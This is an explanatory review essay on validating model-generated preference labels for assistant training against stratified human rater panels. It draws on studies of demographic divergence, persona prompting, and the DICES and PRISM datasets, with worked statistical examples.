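# Designing stratified human subgroup panels to validate synthetic preference labels

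## Why check synthetic preference labels against separate groups of people?

A preference label is a judgment about which of two responses to the same prompt is better. AI companies collect these judgments in large numbers and train chat assistants on them, partly because people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. Human raters originally made the judgments, but language models increasingly make them instead. Labels made by a model are called synthetic preference labels, and they can also rate a single response. Researchers usually validate synthetic labels by counting how often they match the choices of some sample of people. Labels can match most of those choices and still run against the preferences of a small group, so researchers have to recruit raters from each group to find out whether this happens.

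### How a choice between two answers trains an assistant

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey of the field for statisticians, gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of AI responses. Someone asked whether the AI knew who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source. The person preferred the second answer, and the label records only that choice.

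Many such comparisons can train an assistant by two routes. The older route goes through a reward model, which is usually a language model whose last layer now outputs a single number, the score $r$, for a response. The standard assumption linking scores to choices is the Bradley-Terry-Luce model:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

If two responses have equal scores, each is equally likely to be preferred; if the difference is large, the higher-scoring one is almost certain to be preferred. Training adjusts the scores to make the observed choices as probable as possible. Reinforcement learning then changes the assistant so that its responses earn higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. Direct preference optimization, the newer method, uses the same formula without a separate reward model to raise the probability of the preferred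 response relative to the other.

On both routes, the formula uses a single $r$, with no subscript for the annotator. As Liu and colleagues point out, this assumes that all annotators share one preference mechanism. If they don't, the fitted scores can be biased for the population the assistant is meant to serve.

A model can choose the preferred response instead of a human. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, last revised September 2026), Lambert traces the large-scale use of model-made labels to Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic uses for its Claude models. The labeling model reads a prompt, two responses marked A and B, and a principle from a written list, then picks the response that is better and closer to the principle. Early versions compared the probabilities the model gave to "A" and "B" as its next word, but today the model more often writes out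 its reasoning before choosing.

Synthetic preference labels are attractive mostly because they are cheap. Lambert estimates that a human label costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, and a model's label under a cent. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) found that training on either kind of label gave comparable performance on summarization, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. AI feedback has since become a default method, though Lambert doubts that it will ever fully replace human data. As a rule of thumb, he says, human labels have high noise and low bias, and synthetic labels the reverse. Collecting more labels averages out noise but not bias, so it won't correct a labeling model that consistently prefers the wrong responses on some kind of prompt.

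I'd be wrong to leave the human half of that rule unqualified.

Human labels measure, with little bias, only the preferences of the people who gave them. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) compares building a preference dataset to running a survey, and warns that a narrow choice of annotators can amplify bias in models trained on their labels.

### The parts of a panel

A panel is the set of people whom researchers recruit to rate the same items as the labeling model, so that they can compare the panel's ratings with the model's. An item is one prompt and the response or pair of responses to judge. A stratum is a group that the researchers define before recruitment and give its own quota of raters, such as 200 people over 65, regardless of the group's share of the population.

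Two quantities summarize each group's ratings. The label distribution is the share of the group's raters who choose each answer on an item, such as 70% for A and 30% for B. The agreement rate is the share of the group's individual ratings that match the synthetic label. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) gives the usual formula for agreement over a whole dataset, which is the number of matches divided by the number of samples. A subgroup panel applies the same formula within each stratum.

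### A population of nine to one

Suppose group M makes up 90% of a population and group N the other 10%. On some item, 70% of M and 30% of N prefer response A. The labeling model also picks A.

The share of all people who prefer A is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66, so the label matches 66% of people. Two people drawn at random both choose A with probability 0.66² and both choose B with probability 0.34², so they agree about 55% of the time. The label therefore agrees with a random person eleven points more often than another random person does, even though it matches only 30% of N.

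| | Agreement with the synthetic label | Agreement with a randomly drawn person |
|---|---|---|
| Group M (90%) | 70% | 56% |
| Group N (10%) | 30% | 44% |
| Everyone | 66% | 55% |

Replacing a random human rater with the model raises agreement with M from 56% to 70% but lowers agreement with N from 44% to 30%. This is because a random rater sometimes sides with N, either by belonging to it or by being one of the 30% of M who prefer B, while the synthetic label never does.

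None of this depends on the particular numbers. If a share $p$ of people, at least half, hold the majority view, a labeler that always picks the majority's answer beats the average human-human agreement by

$$p - \left[p^2 + (1-p)^2\right] = (1-p)(2p-1)$$

which is never negative. So "agrees with people more than people agree with each other" is roughly what a labeler earns by following the majority.

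The best-known result of this kind comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with human raters 85% of the time on the first turn of a conversation, while humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. At that rate of human agreement on two-way choices, a labeler that always sided with the majority would score between 81% and 89%, depending on how the disagreement is spread over the items, and GPT-4's score is in the middle of that range. Zheng and colleagues interpreted the score as closeness to the majority of humans, which seems right, but their 58 raters were mostly graduate students, and a pooled figure can't show who disagreed. Agreement between humans is still used as a benchmark. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) classed models as "human-like" by comparing their kappa, a measure of agreement corrected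 for chance, with a human-human average of 0.801.

Taking a majority vote first makes the problem worse. In the example, the label matches one random person 66% of the time, the majority of three random people 73% of the time, and the majority of a large sample essentially always. The large-sample majority leaves out N's dissent and that of the 30% of M who prefer B. Agreement also rises in real data. When *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) replaced individual coders with the majority vote of three, agreement between models and humans rose by 0.08 on average on Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure, even though the models hadn't changed.

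A representative sample of 100 people would include only about ten members of N. If N shared M's preferences, pooled agreement would be 70% instead of 66%, but that four-point difference is smaller than the standard error, which is nearly five points with 100 raters. Splitting the results by group would leave an imprecise estimate for N. If three of the ten members of N choose A, the 95% confidence interval for N's true share runs from about 7% to 65%, which doesn't exclude a majority for A. Representative samples are good for estimating the population's average, but about 90% of their raters come from M. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) found in simulations that uniform sampling fails a minority group when the group is small, the budget for human ratings is small and the model errs more often on that group.

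Training then carries the mismatch into the assistant. Fitting the Bradley-Terry-Luce formula to the whole population's choices gives a score difference of about +0.66 in favor of A (the natural logarithm of 66/34; the resemblance to 66% is a coincidence). The difference would be +0.85 for M alone and −0.85 for N alone, so a single score difference can't represent both groups. If every synthetic label is A, the data also lacks the 34% of choices that went against A, and training pushes the two scores as far apart as its other constraints allow.

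### When the minority is the group under discussion

In the example, N is just a group with different tastes, but its views matter more when an item is about N. *When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023) studies ratings of how offensive a text is, where the people a text targets are often a small fraction of its raters. Each text in its data had five raters. With random assignment, a group that makes up 10% of raters would have no member among the five for 59% of texts and a majority for fewer than 1%, so the people a text insults could almost never decide a majority vote on their own.

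Fleisig and colleagues built a model that first predicts which group a text targets and then predicts how members of that group would rate it. Its average error on the target group's mean rating was 0.59 points, compared with 0.76 for a baseline that ignored who the raters were. This improvement shows that the disagreement was partly systematic, since pure noise would have been unpredictable. But the model learned from only the few members of each group who took part, and Fleisig and colleagues call such modeling "no substitute for adequate representation" in the data. They also warn against treating a group as a monolith. In the nine-to-one population, for example, 30% of N prefer A.

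### What a panel can answer

Researchers could use a panel to check whether the labels match the preferences of the whole population, whether they match those of each group, or whether they serve some groups worse than others. These questions sound similar but need different evidence.

The pooled agreement rate measures how well synthetic labels match the population as a whole, with each group weighted by its real share. In the example, the rate is 66%, and a proportional sample estimates it well.

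Checking whether the labels match each group requires a separate estimate for every stratum, precise enough to compare with a standard. Group M's 70% agreement might meet that standard, but group N's 30% would not, even if the pooled figure looks good.

Whether the labels serve some groups worse depends on the gap between groups, and the answer can differ from the answers to the other two questions. Labels that match 55% of every group treat the groups evenly but may be too poor to use for anyone. If labels match 90% of one group and 80% of another, they favor the first group, though they may be good enough for both. The gap is harder to interpret when one group is more divided than another, because no label can match more than half of a group that splits evenly. Internal division doesn't explain the gap in the example, since M and N are equally divided. The best possible label for either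 group would match 70% of it, but only M gets that label.

An experiment on PRISM shows the population's average and a minority's outcome moving in opposite directions. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, let different samples of American participants choose a favorite AI model by average rating, and then computed how well that choice suited the rest. When 100 white participants chose, the result looked better for the population as a whole than when 100 representative participants did, and non-white participants were worse off. (The participants were choosing between whole models here, not checking synthetic labels, but the arithmetic of averages is the same.)

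Which of these questions matters most depends on what the labels are for. Liu and colleagues describe the central statistical challenge with raters who differ as choosing whether to target an average preference, a subgroup's, an individual's or some robust combination. A researcher has to make that choice before recruiting anyone, because it determines how many people each group needs.

Measuring the divergence, or distance, between the synthetic labels and a group's ratings also doesn't settle whose preference should prevail. Fleisig and colleagues argue that members of a targeted group are usually well placed to say whether a statement harms them, because they bear the harm and know it from experience. This argument rests on standing and expertise, and it doesn't obviously apply to disagreements about tone or length. Kirk and colleagues caution that people sometimes prefer things that are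 bad for them, because they are short-sighted or lack information, or things that conflict with the interests of others. In the nine-to-one population, switching the label from A to B would raise N's agreement rate from 30% to 70% and cut M's from 70% to 30%. A panel can measure those four rates, but the case for switching would be very different for a joke about N than for a soup recipe.

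## How far do synthetic labels diverge from particular groups?

In the nine-to-one population, the synthetic label matched 70% of one group and 30% of the other. Real demographic groups usually differ much less than that. Most measured divergences are a few hundredths of the length of the rating scale, small enough that unequal numbers of raters can create or hide them. Almost all the measurements also come from tasks in which people rate one text at a time, while synthetic preference labels are mostly choices between two responses.

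### Whose ratings models match by default

The most detailed measurements come from *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026). It uses 7,210 English texts that 971 people had rated on five-point scales, with tweets rated for intimacy, Reddit comments for offensiveness and workplace emails for politeness. The paper gives the total as 43,402 judgments, about six per text, although its counts for the three tasks add up to 47,740. The researchers asked 23 open-weight models with between 4 and 70 billion parameters the same questions. For each text, they compared the probabilities a model gave to the five answers with the ratings from each group of annotators. The resulting alignment score runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match, and larger misses on the five-point scale lower it more.

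Eleven of the models were base models, trained only to continue text. The other twelve were instruction-tuned, or further trained to follow requests. With no demographic information in the prompt, the instruction-tuned models matched White annotators better than Black annotators by 0.047 on average, and the base models by 0.089. On a five-point scale, a gap of 0.047 is equivalent to 19% of a model's probability having to move one extra step to reach the Black annotators' ratings, and a gap of 0.089 is equivalent to 36%.

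Across the three tasks combined, every model was also closest to college-educated annotators, while the gaps between men and women averaged less than 0.01. But the pattern varies by task. On offensiveness, the White–Black gap in the instruction-tuned models fell to 0.023, and nine of the twelve were closest to annotators with a high-school education or less.

The White–Black gap of 0.047 is a poor basis for planning a panel, because the groups had different numbers of raters. Many texts had only one Black or one Asian annotator. Suppose half of a group would rate an email 2 and half would rate it 3, and a model predicts exactly that split. If only one member of the group rates the email, half of the model's predicted probability is one step away from that rating. The largest possible error is four steps, so the model scores 0.875 instead of 1. With two raters, it would score about 0.94 on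 average. Adding a second rater therefore raises a correct model's score by about 0.06, which is more than the White–Black gap.

Occhipinti and colleagues checked whether unequal numbers of raters affected the gaps by keeping one randomly chosen rating per group and text, and averaging over 20 such draws. The base models' gaps shrank a lot, and a few reversed. The instruction-tuned models' gaps also shrank, but these models all still matched White annotators better than Black annotators. The researchers therefore interpret only the order of the groups, not the sizes of the gaps. A panel can avoid the problem by giving each stratum the same number of raters on each item.

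Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026), in *The Ghost Annotator*, tested whether models lean by default toward some world regions. They had four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters label posts from four content-moderation datasets, and picked out the "ghost predictions", labels that no human annotator gave the post. They used three numbers to describe how unusual each model's ghost predictions were, computed three similar numbers for each annotator, and ranked the annotators by how closely they resembled each model. Only the offensiveness dataset was demographically balanced enough to compare groups.

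If group membership made no difference, about 25% of each group would be in the quarter of annotators nearest to the model. When Lai and colleagues built the models' profiles from the other three datasets, men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa always had the lowest share, at 21% to 22%, and women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania always had the highest, at 28% to 29%.

This is weaker evidence than its consistency suggests. The dataset had 169 of these young men. About 36 of them were in the nearest quarter, where chance would put 42, a difference of roughly one standard error. Lai and colleagues ruled out chance for the similarity scores as a whole, but that isn't a test of this group. When they built the profiles from the same dataset that the annotators had worked on, the men's share ranged from 13% to 27% depending on the model. Reducing every model to three numbers might also make different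 models look alike.

Lai and colleagues suspect that the lean comes from pretraining, but all four of their models were instruction-tuned, so they can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of instruction tuning. Occhipinti and colleagues compared eleven matched pairs of base and instruction-tuned models and found that the racial gap was more robust in the tuned versions once each group had one rating per text. This is evidence against pretraining being the only cause, although race in one dataset and world region in another may not behave the same way.

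### Telling a model to answer as a member of a group

If a model could answer accurately as a Black woman or as a 65-year-old, a developer could simulate each stratum instead of recruiting people from it. The usual method is persona conditioning, which means telling the model to answer as a member of a named group. Occhipinti and colleagues tested it by adding a short profile to the prompt, such as a line saying the rater is White and 35 to 39 years old. They then measured whether the profile brought the model's ratings closer to that group's.

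For base models, conditioning helped slightly in ten of eleven cases. For instruction-tuned models, the average effect was close to zero. Five models improved, two stayed the same and five got worse.

That average hides large differences between groups. Conditioning improved the match with White annotators, men, and people with a college degree or a high-school education, but worsened it with Black and Asian annotators, women, and people with graduate degrees. The gains and losses nearly cancel, so a developer who looked only at the average would conclude that the profiles were harmless. Averaging over tasks also hides that the losses were concentrated in the offensiveness task. On that task, telling a model to answer as a Black annotator lowered its alignment with Black annotators by 0.074. The loss was 0.087 for Black women (95% interval 0.051 to 0.132) and 0.035 each for Asian annotators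 and for women.

Occhipinti and colleagues describe conditioning as helping majority groups and hurting minority groups, which means the simulation is worst for the people a developer would most want to simulate. That description doesn't fit every group, since results got worse for people with graduate degrees and better for people with a high-school education. When they reworded the prompt as an interview in which the model states its own identity, the effect turned negative for all sixteen groups. Conditioning therefore made instruction-tuned models worse at representing Black annotators with both prompts, but the gains for other groups may depend on the wording.

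For each group, the table shows how far its average rating was from the average of all annotators, and how much the profile changed the instruction-tuned models' ratings. Ratings run from 0 to 1, so 0.25 is one step on the five-point scale.

| Group in the profile | Offensiveness: real difference | Offensiveness: shift in the models | Politeness: real difference | Politeness: shift in the models |
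|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 | −0.001 | +0.051 |
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 | +0.028 | +0.003 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 | −0.027 | +0.029 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 | +0.005 | +0.020 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 | +0.001 | +0.009 |
| Black men | +0.061 | +0.063 | +0.050 | +0.005 |
| Black women | +0.061 | +0.104 | +0.016 | −0.011 |

Black annotators rated the comments as more offensive than average by 0.052, but the profile raised the models' ratings by 0.080, about 50% more. Women's ratings were almost exactly average, but their profile still raised the models' ratings by 0.039. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that the profiles trigger a stereotype of the group. The stereotype puts the three racial groups in the right order on offensiveness but not on politeness, where the models' ratings rose for Asian annotators, who rated below average, and hardly changed for Black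 annotators, who rated above it.

In the row for Black men, the shift on offensiveness was almost exactly the right size, yet alignment with Black men still fell. This can happen if a model's ratings were already too high without the profile, because even an increase of the right size then moves them further from the group's. Across models and profiles, the more a profile raised the offensiveness ratings, the more alignment fell (a correlation of −0.93).

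On politeness, the opposite happened. Without a profile, the models gave an average rating of 0.38 where people gave 0.58, so nearly any upward shift improved the score, even though only 5 of 11 profiles moved the ratings in the group's real direction. A better score after adding a profile is therefore weak evidence that a model has captured a group's view, since the profile may only have corrected an error the model makes for everyone.

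These results may not hold for the stronger proprietary models that companies can use for labeling. Among the instruction-tuned models, larger ones matched annotators better overall (a correlation of 0.85 with the logarithm of size). But size had essentially no relation to how much conditioning helped (a correlation of 0.016 across all 23 models), so using a larger model is not an obvious fix. Occhipinti and colleagues also dropped Hispanic and non-binary annotators and people over 70 because there were too few to compare, and a panel would be most useful for these groups.

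### Why other studies look more favorable

*Demographic Prompting at Scale* (Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim, 2026) seems to contradict the finding about race, using offensiveness and politeness ratings from the same original source. The study tested five models of 3 to 12 billion parameters on five tasks, with every combination of the available attributes in the prompt. On offensiveness, race was the only attribute that helped any model, raising a Qwen model's kappa from 0.205 to 0.256.

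Both findings can be true. Kamruzzaman and colleagues scored each model against all annotators together and note that some of their datasets have mostly White annotators. A better match with a White majority could outweigh a worse match with everyone else and raise the pooled kappa.

They also found that a prompt listing every attribute was never the best one. This is probably partly luck, because eight attributes form 28 pairs and 56 triples but only one full set, so pairs and triples have many more chances to produce a high score. But luck wouldn't explain the large losses from adding a single attribute. For example, adding race to a DeepSeek model's politeness prompt lowered kappa from 0.244 to 0.101. At the least, describing a narrow group in more detail doesn't reliably make the simulation of it more accurate.

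Kamruzzaman and colleagues also could not use how strongly an attribute influenced the human ratings to predict whether that attribute would help a model. None of their 25 correlations was significant, though some rested on only five attributes. A developer therefore has to test a profile against people to know whether it works.

Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025) were more optimistic in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*. They had four instruction-tuned models take on annotators' demographic profiles, reason briefly and rate items from five datasets. The best model, Llama 3.3 70B, missed individual offensiveness ratings by 0.778 points on average, compared with 0.815 for always guessing the dataset's mean rating. It did worse than that guess on politeness (0.933 against 0.846) and on how well doctors communicate with patients (1.015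 against 0.873). Across all four models and five datasets, the simulated annotators beat the guess in only 4 of 20 cases.

Xu and colleagues report no gap in accuracy between dominant and minoritized groups, with a few exceptions. This conflicts with Occhipinti and colleagues' findings less than it appears to. Xu and colleagues didn't compare each model with and without a profile, so equal errors across groups don't show that the profiles helped anyone. Their measure also mostly reflects disagreement between individuals. The overshoot for Black annotators on offensiveness is 0.028 on the 0-to-1 scale, or about 0.11 points on a five-point scale, which could easily go unnoticed within an average error of 0.778.

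They then trained a separate model to predict individual annotators' ratings, using mixtures of real and simulated ratings. The simulated ratings reduced its errors on offensiveness and on the safety of chatbot conversations, helped little, if at all, on politeness, and didn't help with the ratings of doctors. Randomly chosen profiles helped more than profiles picked to represent clusters of annotators. This is weak evidence that some of the benefit came from having more training data of any kind, rather than from information about groups.

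Models predict subgroups' answers more accurately after training on real survey responses. *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used 214 World Values Survey questions that 2,012 people in Singapore had answered, and asked models for the most common answer in each of 98 groups. On combinations of attributes held back from training, GPT-4.1 was right 57.4% of the time. Seven smaller open models averaged 45.0%, and training them on the other groups' answers added 17.4 percentage points. However, the held-back groups overlapped with the training groups. Malay Muslims, for example, were held back, but Malays and Muslims were both in the training data, so many of the same respondents had shaped both sets of answers.

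Tan and colleagues warn that this training widened the disparity between groups when the measure accounts for how far off a wrong answer is. Their measure of disparity is relative. Among groups defined by age and ethnicity, the largest average error fell from 0.313 to 0.215 of the answer scale and the smallest from 0.232 to 0.145. The absolute gap therefore narrowed from 0.081 to 0.070, but it grew from 26% to 33% of the largest error. Error fell for every group with complete figures. A panel's designers should decide before they see results whether a developer cares about ratios or differences, because that determines whether a change like this counts as a widening.

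### Could simulated raters be better than real ones?

Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Fallback to Frontline* that models can predict a group's aggregate opinion on a subjective task better than human annotators can, even annotators from that group. They attribute the advantage partly to low variance and do not claim that models have lived experience. They say the conditions for this advantage are common in practice, but accept that human judgment remains essential in some cases.

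A simple calculation shows when low variance would be enough. Suppose the ratings within a group have standard deviation $\sigma$ on some item, and $n$ members rate it. The expected squared error of their average is $\sigma^2/n$. If a model's answer has a systematic error $b$ and hardly any random error, the model is closer on average when

$$b^2 < \frac{\sigma^2}{n}, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad n < \frac{\sigma^2}{b^2}$$

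In the data that Xu and colleagues used, ratings of the same text have a standard deviation of about 0.9 points on both offensiveness and politeness, or roughly 0.22 on the 0-to-1 scale. This is for all annotators together, and I expect it to be a little lower within a group. If a model's only error were the 0.028 overshoot for Black annotators, it would take about 66 raters per text for their average to be more accurate than the model. If the model's error were 0.20, like the average shortfall on politeness, two raters would be enough.

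Amin and colleagues are probably right in some common situations. Many datasets have one or two raters from a minority group on each text, and one person is a poor guide to what a group thinks, so a model with a modest bias could easily estimate the group's view better.

A panel is still needed, because the argument depends on $b$ being small and developers can't know $b$ for a group until its members have rated something. The panel doesn't have to estimate every item well, since averaging across items reduces noise but not bias. Five raters give only a rough estimate for a single text, but an average bias of 0.05 should be easy to detect over 500 texts if enough different people do the rating.

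Simulated raters also vary too little. In *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum*, Sarumi, Welch and colleagues (2025) had Llama 2, a model from 2023, imitate the individual annotators of two datasets. On tweets about Brexit, agreement measured by Krippendorff's alpha was 0.35 among the six human annotators and between 0.58 and 0.81 among the simulated ones, even though the researchers tried settings that make the model's answers more random. On a dataset of abusive messages to chatbots, seven of the eight human annotators resembled the same simulated annotator, a white British woman, and six of the eight simulated annotators resembled none of the humans.

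The model is old and there were few human annotators. The sample prompt also asked whether a tweet expressed hate "towards Brexit" rather than whether it contained hate speech, so the wording may explain some of the mismatch with people. Still, if simulated raters agree too much, adding more of them gives a narrow confidence interval around what may be the wrong value.

The bigger concern is that the labels and the simulated panel could be wrong in the same way. Occhipinti and colleagues tested twelve instruction-tuned models from five developers, and all of them leaned toward White over Black annotators. If a developer used one such model to check another's labels, the two might agree where both diverge from Black raters. Simulated ratings could reasonably help choose which items to show people, since a bad guess there mostly wastes effort, but I don't think they can serve as the standard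 for the labels.

### From ratings to choices between two responses

None of these measurements gives the share of a group's pairwise choices that a synthetic label matches. Tan and colleagues came closest by having a model judge which of two written answers was better, then having three people who were Singaporean or had lived there for at least five years check 100 of the comparisons. On overall quality, the model agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other (a weighted kappa of 0.568 against 0.552). On which answer was truer to the persona, the model's agreement with people was only 0.318. Three raters are too few to split by group, so the comparison can't show which groups' choices the model matched.

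The size of a model's rating error doesn't by itself determine whether the model chooses the wrong response. Suppose a group rates the offensiveness of response A at 0.40 and response B at 0.45, and so prefers A. If a model overestimates both by 0.08, it still picks A. If it overestimates only A by 0.08, perhaps because only A mentions race, it scores A at 0.48 and picks B.

Rating errors change a model's choice between two responses to the same prompt only if the error differs between them. A model can therefore have a large rating bias against a group and still match nearly all of its choices, or have a small average bias and get many close pairs wrong. Studies that compare average ratings don't measure this difference. The rating studies suggest that a panel should be able to detect shifts of around 0.05 on the 0-to-1 scale, or a fifth of a point on a five-point scale. There is no comparable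 figure for pairwise labels, so researchers would need a pilot with real members of each group to estimate how large a gap in agreement to expect.

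## What do DICES and PRISM teach about sampling diverse raters?

Before running a pilot with real members of each group, researchers have to decide whether to give everyone the same items or let people write their own prompts. DICES and PRISM both use deliberately diverse raters, but they make different choices here. DICES has raters judge a shared set of conversations, which makes groups comparable, while PRISM lets participants write their own prompts, which shows what people would actually ask an assistant. A panel that validates synthetic labels needs both shared items and prompts that raters write themselves.

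### The same conversations for every rater

In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) started from about 8,000 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into giving an unsafe answer. Their more balanced dataset, DICES-350, uses 350 of them. They aimed for 120 American raters, ten in each of 12 cells that crossed three age groups (Gen Z, millennials, and Gen X or older) with four racial or ethnic groups (Asian, Black, Latino and White). Each rater answered 16 safety questions about the chatbot's last reply in every conversation. The questions covered harm, unfair bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations, and a single "yes" counted as a rating of unsafe.

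In a crossed design, every rater judges every item. If Black raters called 40% of replies unsafe and White raters called 30% unsafe, the gap could not be due to Black raters having seen worse replies. Researchers can also run a labeling model on the same 350 replies and compare its answers with each group's, item by item.

The main drawback is how much time it takes raters. The median rating took two minutes, so one person needed nearly 12 hours to finish, which limits how many people a study can recruit. After removing 19 raters for poor work, Aroyo and colleagues had 104, of whom 25 were White, 23 Black, 22 Latino, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial. Almost half (49) were Gen Z. The multiracial raters fit none of the four planned groups, so the 12 cells averaged fewer than eight people each. If one person in a cell of eight changes their answer, the share of the cell giving that answer moves by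 12.5 percentage points. Aroyo and colleagues also tried multilevel models, which estimate many groups together but don't increase the number of people in each cell.

In the other dataset, DICES-990, each of the 173 raters (93 in India and 80 in the US) judged a subset of the 990 conversations, which gave 60 to 70 ratings per conversation. The counts imply that an average rater judged about 42% of the conversations. Aroyo and colleagues recruited for country and gender here, and only 11 of the raters were Black. At that rate, each conversation would have four or five Black raters. Even with 70 ratings per conversation, a group gets enough ratings only if it has its own quota.

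### When the crowd and the expert disagree

Each conversation in DICES-350 also has a safety label from a trust and safety expert, which a pool of five experts checked. The expert's label differed from the majority vote of the diverse raters on 34% of conversations. In 30% of conversations (about 105), the expert chose unsafe and the majority did not. The reverse happened in 4% (about 14).

The crowd's label was "unsafe" only if a majority of raters called the reply unsafe, which helps explain why experts labeled more replies unsafe than the crowd did. One "yes" in 16 answers counted as an unsafe rating, yet only 33% of all individual ratings were unsafe. A reply that 40 of the 104 raters considered unsafe would still get a "safe" label. Experts also write the rating guidelines and may apply them more strictly than the public does, for example to a chatbot that promotes a brand.

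The choice of reference can decide whether synthetic labels look good. A labeler that copied the expert perfectly would match the crowd's majority on only 66% of conversations, and the other 34% isn't an error rate for either the expert or the crowd. Developers should compare labels with experts if they want the labels to follow a safety policy, and with the public if they want to know how the public sees the replies. The 34% figure also pools all the raters, so it can't show which groups agreed with the expert.

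Groups differed in how much their members agreed with each other, but the ranking depended on the measure. Latino raters had the highest chance-corrected reliability. White raters had the largest share choosing their group's most popular answer, and multiracial raters had the smallest.

For example, suppose members of one group each call 80% of replies safe but disagree at random about which ones. About 80% of them give the most popular answer to any reply, so the group seems to agree strongly, yet its chance-corrected agreement is zero. Suppose a second group splits 75–25 on every reply, with "safe" the majority answer for half the replies and "unsafe" for the rest. Its majorities are smaller, but its chance-corrected agreement is higher, at 0.25, because its members partly agree on which replies are worse.

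A label can match more of the ratings in a united group than in a divided one, so interpreting a labeler's score requires knowing how much the group's raters agree. Group size doesn't explain the differences in agreement. Small samples tend to exaggerate the share of the most popular answer, which makes a group look more united, but the multiracial group was both the smallest and the most divided.

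### Prompts that participants choose

Kirk and colleagues designed PRISM around the participants' own concerns. In late 2023, 1,500 participants born in 75 countries held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. The researchers asked each person to hold two conversations about anything at all, two about something that reflected their values, and two about something controversial in their community or country. Up to four models answered the opening prompt, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The conversation then continued with the top-rated model, which gave two answers at each turn.

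In PRISM, one person rated all the answers to a prompt, so researchers can turn the ratings into choices without adjusting for how generously that person scores. Someone who gives one answer 80 and another 65 prefers the first, whether or not 80 is a high score for them. Being able to derive choices this way makes PRISM closer than DICES to the data used to train assistants.

PRISM includes UK and US samples matched to the census on age, ethnicity and gender. Each has at least 300 people, the smallest size for which Prolific, the recruitment platform, guaranteed representativeness. The samples were still somewhat skewed, and Kirk and colleagues only partly corrected for this. These two samples leave at most 900 of PRISM's 1,500 participants for the 33 other countries with their own recruitment, or about 27 per country. PRISM therefore covers many countries, but most have too few participants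 to be treated as separate strata.

Because participants chose their own topics, PRISM's prompts can be used to test labels on subjects that a research team writing a fixed list might not have thought to include. When Kirk and colleagues grouped the opening prompts by similarity, they found 22 topics, ranging from abortion and the Israel–Palestine conflict to job searches, recipes and travel.

In PRISM, different groups of people talked about different things. Kirk and colleagues estimated how gender, age, ethnicity, religion and region of birth related to each topic, after accounting for the type of conversation. They found that 11% of the coefficients were significant, compared with about 1% expected by chance. Women and non-binary people talked more about gender and LGBTQ+ issues than men did, older people talked more about elections and travel, and Black participants talked less about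 climate change than White participants.

When groups ask about different topics, their overall agreement with synthetic labels can differ even if the labels match both groups equally well on each topic. Suppose the labels match 80% of each group's choices about recipes and 60% of its choices about abortion. If group X asks about recipes 70% of the time and group Y 30% of the time, and all their other questions are about abortion, overall agreement is 74% for X and 66% for Y.

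| | Recipes | Abortion | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group X (70% recipes) | 80% | 60% | 74% |
| Group Y (30% recipes) | 80% | 60% | 66% |
| Either group with an even mix | 80% | 60% | 70% |

The eight-point gap comes entirely from differences in topic. Such differences can also hide a real gap if the labels are less accurate for the group that tends to ask easier questions.

Researchers can reweight each group to the same mix of topics, as in the last row. In PRISM this would only partly solve the problem, because about 30% of opening prompts didn't fit any of the 22 topics, and people can ask very different questions within a topic. For example, "Religion & Spirituality" might include both a religious person's question about how to pray and an atheist's question about why people believe in God.

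The unadjusted figures are still correct. They measure how well labels match each group on the questions its members actually ask, and for group Y that match is 66%. Reweighting shows whether the labeler handles the two groups differently when they ask about the same things.

Assigning prompts to people removes the link between person and topic. *PERSONA* (2024) drew 150 training prompts for each profile from a common pool of 3,000, and it contrasts this approach with PRISM's. But its profiles are synthetic, so they can't replace a human panel.

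Kirk and colleagues found clusters of near-identical prompts in PRISM. For example, seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked "Does God exist?" Of these clusters, 84% were at least as demographically mixed as random sampling would predict, so different groups don't discuss entirely separate topics. People's preferences still differed when the prompt was the same.

Still, people with the same prompt mostly rated different items, because an item includes the responses as well as the prompt. If each set of four was a random draw from the 21 models, two people had about a 15% chance of seeing at least two of the same models. Even then, each model would usually have worded its answers differently for each person, because the models sampled their responses with some randomness. PRISM can therefore show that religious and irreligious people disagree about a subject, but rarely that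 they disagree about the same two answers.

### Choosing a model with 100 people

Kirk and colleagues also used PRISM to test how much a ranking of models depends on who gives the feedback. They ranked the 21 models by their wins in head-to-head comparisons and repeated the ranking with 1,000 random samples of 100 people. The ranking varied a lot between samples, with the collective preference spread fairly evenly among the top ten models. This isn't too surprising, because 100 people supply only about 535 conversations in the balanced data they used. Each model therefore appears in roughly 100 opening turns, which have to cover comparisons with 20 other models.

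Rankings also changed by region. Relative to their overall ranks, PaLM 2 fell four places among US participants, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model fell seven places in Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven places in Africa. Some of these shifts probably reflect real differences in taste or topic, but noise probably explains much of the change, since random samples of 100 people also reshuffle the top ten. To interpret a group's shift, researchers have to compare it with the shifts in random samples of the same size.

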